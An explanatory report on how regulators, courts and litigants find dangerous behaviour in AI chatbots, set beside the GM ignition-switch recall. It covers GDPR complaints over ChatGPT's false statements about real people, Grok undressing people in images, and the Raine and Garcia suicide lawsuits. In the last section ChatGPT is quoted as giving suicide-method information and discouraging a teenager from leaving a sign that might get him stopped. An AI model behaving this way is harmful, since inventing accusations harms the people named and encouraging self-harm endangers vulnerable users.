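An earlier complaint concerned a much smaller error, a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT kept giving for a public figure. noyb filed the complaint with the Austrian authority on April 29, 2024, without naming him, but Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) identifies him as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. OpenAI said that it could not prevent the error, and did not disclose where the date came from. Besides a correction, the complaint sought an investigation into what OpenAI does to keep its models' statements about people accurate, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*. Such an investigation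 could reveal how the model behaves towards everyone.

In November 2023, OpenAI told Italy's supervisory authority, the Garante, how it deals with a single false statement, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Where possible, OpenAI trains the model further to correct the error. Otherwise it keeps the person's details out of ChatGPT's answers altogether. This is a poor remedy for a public figure because it removes the correct details along with the wrong date. Like the remedy for the tenant with the late rent mark, either fix helps only one person. The model remains just as likely to invent things about other people.

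### Why the complaints went to Dublin

When a company's use of data affects people in several countries, the GDPR gives the lead to the authority in the country where the company has its main European establishment. This rule is often called the one-stop shop. OpenAI's lead authority has been Ireland's since February 15, 2024.

In Holmen's complaint, noyb tried to prevent Ireland from becoming the lead authority. It argued that the Dublin office was a formality, because a LinkedIn search showed only 22 staff there, mostly in sales and customer support, while people in the United States decided how the model worked. The argument failed, and Ireland was the lead authority by June 30, 2025. noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

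The Schrems complaint took longer to reach Dublin. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority first tried to broker a settlement, then decided in September 2024 that the case was not solely Austria's. A complaint-handling unit in Dublin received the complaint in January 2025, almost nine months after noyb filed it.

In another case, a Dutch resident filed a complaint against OpenAI in October 2023. According to the Data Protection Commission (2026), Ireland's supervisory authority, OpenAI handed over the personal data it held, said it had not found the complainant's email address in its training data, and promised to filter that person's verified details out of future training. The Irish authority asked the complainant to object if this was not enough, heard nothing, and treated the matter as settled in May 2025. That may have been a fair result for the complainant,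 but a search for an email address does not show what a model would output about its owner, and nobody was required to test that.

Sending all complaints to one authority can help bring dangerous behaviour to light. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher in Poland, had complained that ChatGPT invented biographical details, and that the French authority had received at least five complaints. A regulator with all of these and the Austrian and Norwegian cases could recognise a general tendency that no complainant could prove from one conversation. By March 2026, though, only Italy had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT.

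### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and Replika

On March 20, 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit cards. The Italian authority learned of this from the press and opened a case without waiting for a complaint. Ten days later it ordered OpenAI to stop processing data about people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there.

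The bug was in the software that delivers answers to users and had nothing to do with how the language model behaves. But once the authority was looking at ChatGPT, it raised other concerns. OpenAI had not told people that it was training models on their data or given a legal basis for doing so. ChatGPT sometimes misrepresented real people. And children could get unsuitable answers because there was no age check.

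On April 11 the Italian authority suspended its order subject to nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain how it used data for training, let people object to that use, offer a way to correct or delete false statements, and ask users their age. The Cross-Border Data Forum, otherwise sceptical about the enforcement record, credits the order with bringing concrete changes within weeks to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI later confirmed that people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to object to training on their data until the authority intervened.

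OpenAI also said in its defence that it had received no complaints or data requests in the four months between ChatGPT's launch and the order, so users had presumably suffered no harm. By then ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy. The Garante concluded instead that OpenAI had told people too little during that period for them to exercise their rights. This is close to the case in the worked example where no tenant can notice the harm, so nobody complains.

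In November 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach to the authority, settle on a legal basis before launch, inform people properly, check ages and run the public information campaign it had been ordered to run. The authority made no ruling on ChatGPT's false statements about people, the charge that came closest to dangerous model behaviour. Because OpenAI was still working on accuracy, the authority considered any breach to be continuing, which made it a matter for the new lead authority in Dublin.

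PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that a court in Rome annulled the rest of the decision too, on March 18, 2026. The Italian authority had argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before Ireland took the lead. The court held that every unfinished case had to move to Dublin, whatever kind of breach it concerned. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that a court would otherwise have to examine the merits to learn which authority could decide them. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

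In February 2023 the authority had already blocked Replika in Italy, citing risks to children, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). Users of the app talk to a virtual friend or romantic partner. Its developer, Luka, claimed to exclude minors but had no means of checking anyone's age. The authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and an appeal was pending when it announced the fine.

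The Garante's *AI* (2025) also mentions technical checks, which showed that Replika's new age verification was still deficient. Regulators rarely test chatbot products in these cases, but here the Garante tested the age verification and not what the virtual friend said to children who got past it. The Garante has since opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model and assessed its risks.

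### Grok's images of real people

In January 2026, Grok caused a worldwide backlash by editing pictures to undress people at X users' request, for instance by putting women in transparent bikinis. Researchers said some of the images appeared to show children. X then restricted the feature, but not enough to satisfy European authorities, according to PBS's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*.

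On February 17 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into the creation and publication of such images of people in Europe, including children. European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026) lists earlier reactions by other authorities: a European Commission investigation from January under a different law, a British inquiry, a French raid on X's Paris offices, and bans in Indonesia and Malaysia.

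Grok's images appeared on a public network owned by the same company as the chatbot, so nobody needed a right of access to discover them. ChatGPT produced its story about Holmen in a private conversation, which outsiders could learn about only because he published it. The difference in speed between the two cases has more to do with how public the outputs were than with the law, which was the same for both.

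The Irish inquiry can still reveal what X knew beforehand, because it covers X's duty to assess the impact of risky data uses in advance. Companies normally keep such assessments private, so the inquiry may give outsiders their first chance to learn whether anyone at X had considered that users would ask Grok to undress people.

### How often complaints end in a decision

| Case | Opened | Handled by | Result |
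|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | February 2023 | Italy | €5 million fine after 26 months, with an appeal pending |
| Launch of ChatGPT | March 2023 | Italy | €15 million fine after 19 months, which a court annulled 16 months later |
| Dutch complaint about OpenAI | October 2023 | Netherlands, then Ireland | Settlement after 19 months, without a finding |
| Schrems's date of birth | April 2024 | Austria, then Ireland | Still pending after 29 months |
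| Holmen's invented crimes | March 2025 | Norway, then Ireland | Still pending after 20 months |
| Grok's images | February 2026 | Ireland | Inquiry within weeks of the backlash |

Outcomes like these also occur in cases that don't involve chatbots. PPC Land cites European Data Protection Board figures showing that only 1.3% of GDPR cases in Europe led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. In 2025 Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000. A letter from the regulator is enough to solve many disputes, so a low rate of fines is not in itself a failure. In Ireland, for example, the most common complaint is that a company has not answered an access request. But regulators tend to publish detailed findings when they make formal decisions, so those that settle nearly every case publish little about what went wrong.

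The Irish authority received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. The Law Society of Ireland's *‘Unprecedented’ caseload for data watchdog* reports that the authority closed 11,734 cases, including 208 cross-border complaints on which it was the lead authority. It also completed four large inquiries, which resulted in fines of about €531 million, including €530 million for TikTok.

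Part of the increase comes from AI. Many people now use chatbots to write their complaints, and some paste the prompt into the form along with the answer, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026). This weakens one of the attractions of the "fire alarm" model, in which citizens do much of the overseer's work. Complaining has become easier, but each complaint is now longer and more complicated, so regulators have more to read before they reach a serious one about a model's behaviour.

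Well-organised complainants have not done much better. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 complaints against OpenAI, Meta and X in October 2026, not including Holmen's. The group had lost six, and 14 were pending. Regulators can move faster when they choose the case themselves. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to the High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts, and by September X had agreed to stop permanently.

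Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, adopted in November 2025 and applicable from April 2027, will limit cross-border investigations to 15 months, or 27 in the most complex cases. The Schrems complaint had already been open longer than that by October 2026. The regulation will also let an authority close a complaint early if the company has fixed the problem and the complainant does not object, which is much how the Dutch complaint ended. People will probably get recourse sooner under these rules, but early closure gives an authority little reason to examine the model.

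### The 72-hour rule

The GDPR also contains a reporting duty that does not depend on complaints. A company that learns of a personal data breach must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where possible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected.

A user reported the ChatGPT bug to OpenAI on the morning of March 20, 2023, and OpenAI fixed it that day. On March 23 it told the Irish authority how many people were possibly affected in each country (440 in Italy), and it emailed those people the next day. Holmen's complaint, by comparison, had produced no finding after 20 months.

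But OpenAI notified Ireland's regulator and assumed it would pass the information on. Because OpenAI had no European establishment yet, it had to notify the regulator in every country with affected users. Italy's regulator first learned of the breach from journalists. The breach would have been missing from Italy's notification figures even though OpenAI had reported it, which is one reason such figures are hard to interpret. Ireland recorded 6,521 breaches in 2025. Notifications fell by 16% while complaints rose sharply, and it is impossible to tell from the total whether companies had fewer breaches or reported fewer of them. Almost half of the cases involved data sent to the wrong recipient.

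The duty's main limit is that it covers only breaches, meaning security failures through which somebody loses, alters or discloses personal data. OpenAI had three days to report the exposure of a list of conversation titles, but this rule did not require it to report that ChatGPT had falsely accused a man of a double murder. The duty also doesn't apply when Grok undresses someone in an image on request, because no security has failed in either case. The EU AI Act has its own reporting rule for serious incidents.

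The GDPR's duty to assess risks in advance is broader, but it revealed little in time. OpenAI's first draft of the assessment for ChatGPT is dated February 24, 2023, twelve weeks after the launch. The Italian authority received a copy in May, and only because it had asked OpenAI how ChatGPT worked.

### What regulators learned about the models

The most useful material came from OpenAI's answers to questions the Italian authority asked under its investigative powers. OpenAI said that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources, and that it could not exclude all personal information because the model needs it to learn how language works. It conceded that no large language model can be completely accurate, and described how it corrects or blocks false statements about individuals.

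The company made these statements about itself. The Garante does not report any test of its own on how often ChatGPT produces false statements about people, and OpenAI's evidence was a study that ranked its models' error rates among the lowest of the main chatbots. The Italian file contains no error rate for private individuals who appear very little in the model's training data, which would be the relevant figure for someone in Holmen's position.

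Europe's authorities came closest to a joint view in May 2024, when their ChatGPT task force concluded that warning users about errors helped with transparency but did not satisfy the accuracy principle, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. This was a preliminary legal opinion, not a measurement of accuracy. Four Canadian privacy regulators went further in May 2026, when they completed a joint investigation of ChatGPT and published a 128-page report that covers accuracy among other issues, according to PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026).

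The complaints supplied the clearest example of dangerous output, breach notification was the fastest channel, and the regulator's questions brought out the most about how the models work. In the Italian case, nobody asked those questions until a bug unrelated to the model prompted them.

Regulators may also learn of problems through private talks with companies. *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) disclosed on December 4 that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had spent recent weeks in talks with several global technology companies about AI agents. Such talks can alert a regulator to a problem long before a formal inquiry would, but other companies that use the same models will not hear of it unless the regulator publishes what it learns.

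### The five questions

1. **Who noticed first?** Holmen and Schrems found the false statements by asking ChatGPT about themselves. A user alerted OpenAI to the bug. Grok's images were there for anyone on X to see, and researchers pointed out that some appeared to show children.
2. **How long did it take?** OpenAI learned of the bug within hours, Ireland within three days and Italy within ten. The Irish inquiry into Grok followed the backlash by a matter of weeks. The two complaints about false statements were still waiting for a decision after 20 and 29 months.
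3. **Who attributed the behaviour?** Nobody had to, because each output came from a chatbot whose maker everyone knew. What no complainant or regulator established was why ChatGPT had produced the false statements, or how often it did so.
4. **What became public?** Holmen's complaint quotes ChatGPT's answer in full. The Italian decision describes OpenAI's methods, with some passages blacked out, but the authority removed it from its website after the court suspended it. Copies are still available elsewhere.
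5. **What changed?** OpenAI added privacy notices, a way to object to training and age checks after Italy's order, and X restricted Grok's image editing after the outcry. The court's annulment cancelled the fine, but those changes had come long before it. None of the European decisions required OpenAI to measure how often ChatGPT makes false accusations against real people.

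## The General Motors ignition switch

A defect in cars made by General Motors (GM) shows how lawsuits and reporting duties work side by side over many years, which most of the chatbot complaints are too recent to show. Families sued over the defect, and the law also required GM to report it. In several small cars the ignition switch turned so easily that a bump from the driver's knee could shut off the engine on the road. The driver then lost power steering and power brakes, and in a crash the airbags might not inflate.

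### From a failed test to a recall

GM admitted most of the facts below in a 2015 settlement, which is part of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). The regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

| Date | Inside GM | Outside GM |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | Tests show that the switch turns too easily, but the engineer in charge approves it | The Saturn Ion goes on sale with the switch |
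| 2003 | | Drivers tell NHTSA that their Ions stall on the road |
| July 2004 | GM learns of a fatal Ion crash in which the airbags failed | |
| November 2004–March 2005 | Engineers consider several fixes and reject them all | Dealers get a notice about stalling |
| June 2005 | Two safety executives find that a knee can switch off a Chevrolet Cobalt | GM tells the press that this is not a safety problem |
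| April 2006 | The engineer orders a stronger switch for new cars but keeps the old part number | |
| February–April 2007 | | A state trooper and a crash investigation for NHTSA connect the switch with failed airbags |
| November 2007 | | NHTSA decides not to investigate the airbags |
| March 2010 | | Brooke Melton dies in a Cobalt in Georgia |
| Spring 2012 | Engineers trace the airbag failures to the switch | |
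| April 2013 | GM's lawyers learn that the switch had changed | The Melton family's lawyer shows them X-rays |
| February 7, 2014 | GM begins the recall | NHTSA and the public learn of the defect |

GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall took so long, and he summarised the findings for the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014). The engineers who studied the problem in 2004 and 2005 knew that the cars stalled but did not realise that the airbags would fail too. They therefore judged each fix by its cost, and turned down a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Yet some GM employees had understood since 2001 that an airbag cannot work without power. Shavell's basic model assumes that a firm knows its own risk, but at GM different people knew different parts of it, and the threat of damages did not make them put the parts together.

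### A deadline that started with GM's own decision

A US carmaker must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety, as NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) explains. At GM, only a committee of three vice-presidents could make that determination, and no employee could notify NHTSA until the committee had made it.

From the spring of 2012, several engineers and lawyers knew that the switch could disable airbags. But they handled the matter outside the normal recall process until late 2013, while they worked on a remedy and on a complete explanation for NHTSA. By the government's count, which GM accepted, the company missed the five-day deadline by about 20 months. During that time GM staff gave NHTSA two presentations on how promptly the company dealt with safety defects, and did not mention the switch.

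GM also chose its words with NHTSA's attention in mind. Carmakers must send the regulator copies of the technical bulletins they issue to dealers. A GM manager kept the word "stall" out of a 2005 bulletin about the switch because NHTSA was sensitive to stalling, even though customers would naturally use the word. A dealer who searched for "stall" would therefore not have found the bulletin, which offered customers a free key insert. Only about 430 customers received the insert in nine years.

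### What NHTSA had and why it declined to investigate

The TREAD Act of 2000 allowed NHTSA to require reports from carmakers even when they have not admitted that anything is unsafe. Every quarter, manufacturers send it counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims, along with individual reports from the field. They must also report every claim or notice of a death or injury. If a family makes a claim against GM over a fatal crash, GM has to tell NHTSA, so this part of the duty depends on affected people.

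According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), before February 2014 the regulator held 9,266 consumer complaints, about 15,600 field reports and about 2,000 death and injury reports on the recalled models. About 90 of the death and injury reports involved a death. These totals cover every kind of problem with the cars, so most of the reports may have had nothing to do with the switch.

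Some reports described the defect exactly. A Cobalt owner wrote in June 2005 that "the slightest touch" would shut off the car while it was moving. But manufacturers had to sort their reports under 24 broad codes, while a car has more than 15,000 components. GM filed one employee's account of the faulty switch under "Engine and Engine Cooling" and another under "Electrical". NHTSA's contractors filed a driver's complaint about the switch partly under headlights.

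The best evidence came from a crash in Wisconsin in October 2006 that killed two teenagers. The state trooper who examined the Cobalt searched NHTSA's public website, found five complaints about Cobalts switching off, and concluded that the key had probably slipped and disabled the airbags. NHTSA had the trooper's report by June 2007, but neither of the two employees who reviewed it noted the connection. NHTSA's crash investigators had sent the defects office their own report in April, which listed the switch as a possible cause, but the office did not review it.

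In September 2007 an employee proposed an investigation of failed airbags in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November without recording why. Staff later told the Office of Inspector General that the panel had blamed unbelted drivers and cars leaving the road, and that this reasoning rested on a flawed understanding of airbags. An investigator had also argued that the rate of complaints was no higher than for similar cars. A senior official still wanted the issue watched, but the employee assigned to it left in 2008 and nobody took over.

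In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 models with possible airbag problems. The Cobalt ranked only 15th for consumer complaints, but it ranked fourth for deaths and second for injuries in the reports that manufacturers had to file. The compulsory reports gave the stronger warning, perhaps because people killed in crashes could not complain and survivors rarely knew what position the key had been in. NHTSA did not act on the warning. In 2012 GM began to send most of its documents in a newer Word format that NHTSA's software could not read. Before the recall, staff read only one of 13 airbag reports that may have concerned the switch.

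Thousands of complaints reached NHTSA, but by 2014 one employee did the first reading of about 330 a day, often in seconds, and some staff assigned to airbags had no training in them. The audit did not examine whether GM had sent everything it should have. In its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014), the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, complains that Valukas did not study the death and injury reports either. According to the letter, NHTSA had asked GM for the records behind 17 of 19 relevant death reports between 2004 and 2007. NHTSA therefore did follow up, but it did not recognise what it received.

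### How the Meltons' engineer found the changed part

Brooke Melton was 29 when she died. Her parents sued GM, and their lawyer, Lance Cooper, first suspected the power steering. Cooper told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that data from the car's black box later showed that the key had been in the accessory position and that the engine had stopped a few seconds before the crash.

NSPE's *Florida PE Helps Solve GM Ignition Switch Mystery* (2014) describes the work of Mark Hood, an engineer Cooper hired in October 2012. Hood compared a switch from a 2005 Cobalt with a replacement from a dealer and found that the older one turned more easily. He collected more switches from salvage yards, measured them, X-rayed some and took them apart. The newer switches had a longer plunger, the small part that holds the key in position. Exhibits from Hood's firm, McSwain Engineering (2014), list the torque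 needed to turn the key as 9.24 newton-centimetres for the 2005 switch and 17.57 for the replacement. GM's own minimum was 15. Both switches had the same part number, so a mechanic could not have told them apart without opening them.

Cooper asked in discovery whether GM had changed the design, and GM denied any change that would affect how easily the key turned. On April 29, 2013, Cooper questioned the engineer in charge of the switch under oath and showed him the X-rays, but the engineer denied knowing of a change. The next day, the engineer took apart two switches and saw the difference.

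This answered a question that had puzzled GM's own investigators for a year. In May 2012 they tested switches from scrapped cars and found that those built after some point in 2006 were sound. They could not explain the difference, because the part number was the same and the engineer had told them that nothing relevant had changed. Fortune (2014) quotes Valukas's conclusion that the unchanged part number kept investigators from the truth "for years".

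Discovery also gave Cooper the records of the engineering inquiries from 2004 and 2005. In July 2013 GM's outside lawyers warned that he could use them to argue compellingly that GM had known of the defect since the first Cobalts and done essentially nothing about it. GM settled at the end of August for $5 million. The lawsuit never produced proof that the engineer had ordered the new switch in 2006. GM received that proof from its supplier in October, and Hood learned of the order only after the recall.

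The suit probably brought the recall forward, since GM had been waiting for an explanation of why some switches worked properly. But the suit also caused some delay. Days after the engineer's testimony, GM's lawyers hired an outside expert for the case, and the company's safety investigator understood that he should wait for the expert's findings. In June a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when the airbag in his 2007 Cobalt failed. By July the expert had confirmed what Hood had already shown.

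### What the settlements kept hidden

For five months after the Melton settlement, neither NHTSA nor other owners knew what the X-rays had revealed. Earlier cases had ended similarly. After a nursing student died in Tennessee, a GM engineer told the company's lawyers that the airbags had failed because the car's power was off. That exposed GM to punitive damages, and it settled three months later.

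In another case, a woman had survived a crash in Virginia with serious head injuries. In June 2012 an expert for her side concluded that the switch had disabled the airbags, relying partly on GM's bulletin and a university study of the Wisconsin crash. GM's lawyers discussed the expert's report in July, and a newly hired lawyer asked why the company had not recalled the Cobalt. NHTSA did not hear of the finding. Hood began work on the same switch four months after the expert's report.

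GM had to report death and injury claims to NHTSA, but a settlement could still hide the explanation that the family's lawyers and experts had paid to find. In *Secret Settlements Fueled GM's Latest Ethical Inferno* (2014), the legal ethicist Richard Zitrin accused GM of resisting discovery and then demanding secrecy from the claimants who persisted until they found the evidence. Zitrin relied on press reports, but the incentive is clear enough. The more damaging the evidence, the more a company will pay to avoid a trial. A family may reasonably prefer the money to years in court, but the next family then has to pay for the same investigation.

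After the recall, the Meltons asked GM to cancel their settlement and sued again, alleging that the company had concealed the defect and withheld evidence. A judge refused to dismiss the case, according to LexisNexis. GM settled this case too, on confidential terms, in March 2015 (Claims Journal, 2015).

### Cars, deaths and penalties

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cars in the US recall | 2,190,934 |
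| Deaths that GM acknowledged by September 2015 | 15 |
| Death claims that GM's compensation fund had accepted by June 12, 2015 | 114 |
| Injury claims that the fund had accepted by the same date | 229 |
| Civil penalty for late notice to NHTSA | $35 million |
| Payment to the US government to settle the criminal case | $900 million |

GM's figure of 15 covers only crashes in which the switch may have stopped the front airbags from inflating. It seems to leave out Brooke Melton, since nobody claimed that her front airbag should have inflated. The fund was still deciding claims in June, and by September Bloomberg (2015) reported at least 124 deaths linked to the switch.

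The recall included 823,788 later cars because mechanics might have fitted old switches in them during repairs. If GM had given the new switch its own part number, it could probably have excluded many of them.

The $35 million penalty was the most the law allowed for a related series of violations, and came to about $16 a car. The limit for each car was $7,000, so without the cap on the total, the penalty could have exceeded $15 billion. Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a defect, so prosecutors charged GM with a scheme to conceal facts from NHTSA and with wire fraud. They agreed to drop the charges after three years if GM kept to the terms. At the time of the agreement, they had charged no individuals. GM also set aside $575 million to settle most of the civil suits, according to the Associated Press' *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue*.

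### Which features carry over to AI models

The five-day deadline would have the same problem for AI. If a developer must report a behaviour only after deciding that it is dangerous, it can keep studying the behaviour and put off the decision. A deadline that runs from a set event, such as a death claim, leaves less room for delay. The TREAD Act had such a rule, but GM's reports were of little use to a regulator whose staff did not understand airbags. A regulator that received thousands of reports about AI agents would need staff who could recognise the same fault under different descriptions.

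Much as GM changed the switch without changing its part number, a developer can alter a model and keep offering it under the same name. Users who saw a fault last month may then be unable to show that anything has changed. Confidential settlements in the product liability suits over chatbots could hide evidence as easily as settlements over switches can.

Hood's method would be hard to use on a hosted AI model. He could buy the new switch from a dealer and find old ones in salvage yards, and GM had no way to take them back. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so once the developer changes or withdraws it, outsiders can no longer test the version that caused the harm unless the developer has kept a copy and a court or regulator orders access. Models that anyone can download are an exception. Evidence of what happened is also harder to get, because the developer or the company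 that deployed a hosted model usually holds its logs, whereas the black box was in the Meltons' car. The fault itself may be harder to reproduce, since a model may misbehave only once in hundreds of runs, while anyone can measure the force needed to turn a switch.

Hosting has a large safety advantage because a developer can correct a hosted model for everyone at once, whereas GM had to find more than two million cars and persuade their owners to bring them in. But the same update can remove evidence of the fault, so a duty to keep old versions and logs would have to preserve that evidence, as salvage yards did for Hood.

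### The five questions

1. **Who noticed first?** GM and its supplier knew from tests in 2001 that the switch turned too easily. Drivers noticed the stalling by 2003. The Wisconsin trooper connected it with the airbags in February 2007, five years before GM's engineers did.
2. **How long did it take?** NHTSA had its first complaint about an Ion stalling in May 2003 and learned of the defect from GM almost 11 years later. The Meltons needed about three years from the crash to show that the part had changed.
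3. **Who attributed the behaviour?** GM's engineers traced the airbag failures to the switch in 2012, and the Virginia expert did so independently within months. Hood found the change that explained why newer cars were safe.
4. **What became public?** Before the recall, the public had complaints on NHTSA's website and GM's assurance that stalling was not a safety issue. The full history came out afterwards, mainly through Valukas's investigation, which drew on more than 230 witnesses and 41 million documents, and through the facts that GM admitted to prosecutors.
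5. **What changed?** GM replaced the switches and dismissed 15 employees. Under its agreement with NHTSA, it may no longer postpone a recall decision because it has not found the exact cause or a remedy. NHTSA accepted all 17 of the audit's recommendations, but in a follow-up on earlier ones the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that it had written a training plan for its investigators and not carried it out.

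## Lawsuits over deaths and self-harm linked to chatbots

The Meltons' lawyer needed an engineer and a collection of old switches to show what was wrong with one car. Families who sue over chatbots often start with better evidence, because the conversations are still on the phone or laptop of the person who died. They can read what the chatbot wrote, but they don't know what the company had tested, what its monitoring had picked up, or whether anyone there had looked at it.

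Plaintiffs in these cases allege that chatbots encouraged suicide, helped users plan it, or reinforced delusions that ended in violence. The main cases against OpenAI were still undecided in early December 2026, so the conduct they describe is mostly unproven.

### What a family has to prove

Most of the suits claim that the chatbot had a defective design, that the company failed to warn users, and that it was negligent. In California, where most of the cases against OpenAI are, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, a plaintiff can show that the design caused the harm, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. For a failure-to-warn claim, a plaintiff must show that the company knew of or could have discovered a risk that ordinary users would not have recognised, and that it did not adequately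 disclose that risk. Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable company would have taken.

The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide make all three claims in *Raine v. OpenAI*. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, they call ChatGPT's design defective because it stored personal details, imitated empathy and flattered the user. They say OpenAI hid from customers that the safeguards weaken in long conversations. They also accuse the company of compressing months of planned safety tests into a week before it released GPT-4o, the model their son used.

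Each claim also requires proof that the company's product or conduct helped cause the harm. That is difficult after a suicide, which courts have traditionally tended to treat as the person's own act. Companies can also point to other causes. In one message quoted by the family's lawyers, the Raines' son wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

A company can be liable for design defects and failure to warn even if it was careful. This strict liability applies to products, not services, and courts have usually treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, however, expressly counts software as a product. If a chatbot is a product, the company faces a well-developed body of law that some would call "highly punitive", according to George Mason University (2026).

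A plaintiff who loses that argument can still claim negligence. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. A negligence claim may even bring more to light, because the family's lawyers have to find out what the company knew. That gives them a strong reason to ask for test results and internal warnings, whereas they may need little more than the chats to prove that a chatbot is less safe than consumers expect.

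### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, in federal court in Florida. She alleged that the app had presented itself to her son as a real person and as a lover.

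A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss claims that would fail even if every alleged fact were true. If the judge agrees, the plaintiff gets little or no discovery. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects chatbot output as speech. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage", although she accepted that users have a right to receive it. She dismissed a claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, according to Futurism, but let Garcia pursue claims against Google as well.

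Conway treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not claims about "ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A missing age check would presumably count as a defect, and a fictional character's opinions would not. Many harmful replies are harder to classify, because what a chatbot writes results from how the developer designed and trained it.

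Tech Justice Law, a group that represented Garcia, announced that the ruling made the language model a product and that the First Amendment did not apply. That goes further than the order, which left the speech question open. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades and that the judge, Conway, gave the issue only cursory attention. The law professor Eric Goldman expected the decision to encourage more such suits. He wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that it might give the plaintiffs false hope, or that their lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

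Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, on undisclosed terms, before a jury heard the evidence or a higher court ruled on the question. Conway's ruling therefore binds no other judge. But Garcia (2025) had already testified to a Senate committee in September 2025, and she supported her account with filings from the case, including her complaint and the company's motion to dismiss it.

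Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 threatens evidence as well as compensation. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company and makes claimants compete with its other creditors. It also made users' conversations an asset that could be sold. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to selling them. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI announced that the buyer would receive user data, except data from users under 18. This exclusion protects children's privacy, but a bereaved family that has not yet sued would want those records, and they may be lost if no court orders anyone to keep them.

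### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, and later amended their complaint. Public information about the case comes from several sources, some much more reliable than others.

Adam's parents found the chats when they searched his devices after his death. Their lawyers say that OpenAI's role would otherwise have remained hidden forever. In the passages they quote, ChatGPT gives information about suicide methods, sometimes along with crisis service details. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT told him not to. Days later, it offered to help him write a letter to his parents.

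OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) calls these quotations "selective portions" that need more context, but does not call them false. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, along with what it describes as difficult facts about Adam's mental health and circumstances. The family then chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. A jury should therefore be able to judge the exchanges in context, including how often ChatGPT urged him to get help.

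The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's moderation system tracked Adam's decline in real time. They say that it flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week in April. Yet it gave his last photograph, which showed what he was about to use, a self-harm score of 0%.

It is unclear how much of this OpenAI recorded at the time. The lawyers attribute the zero score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use, so they may have run Adam's saved chats through it themselves. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected rather than what it did detect. Even if OpenAI's systems had flagged messages at the time, that would not mean an employee had read them.

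The amended complaint draws heavily on documents that OpenAI had published. Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests involving self-harm. The company then instructed it to give users "a space" to feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. Anyone can check these texts, but it is harder to verify the allegation that OpenAI made the changes to keep people chatting for longer. The company may have made them because a flat refusal can leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to.

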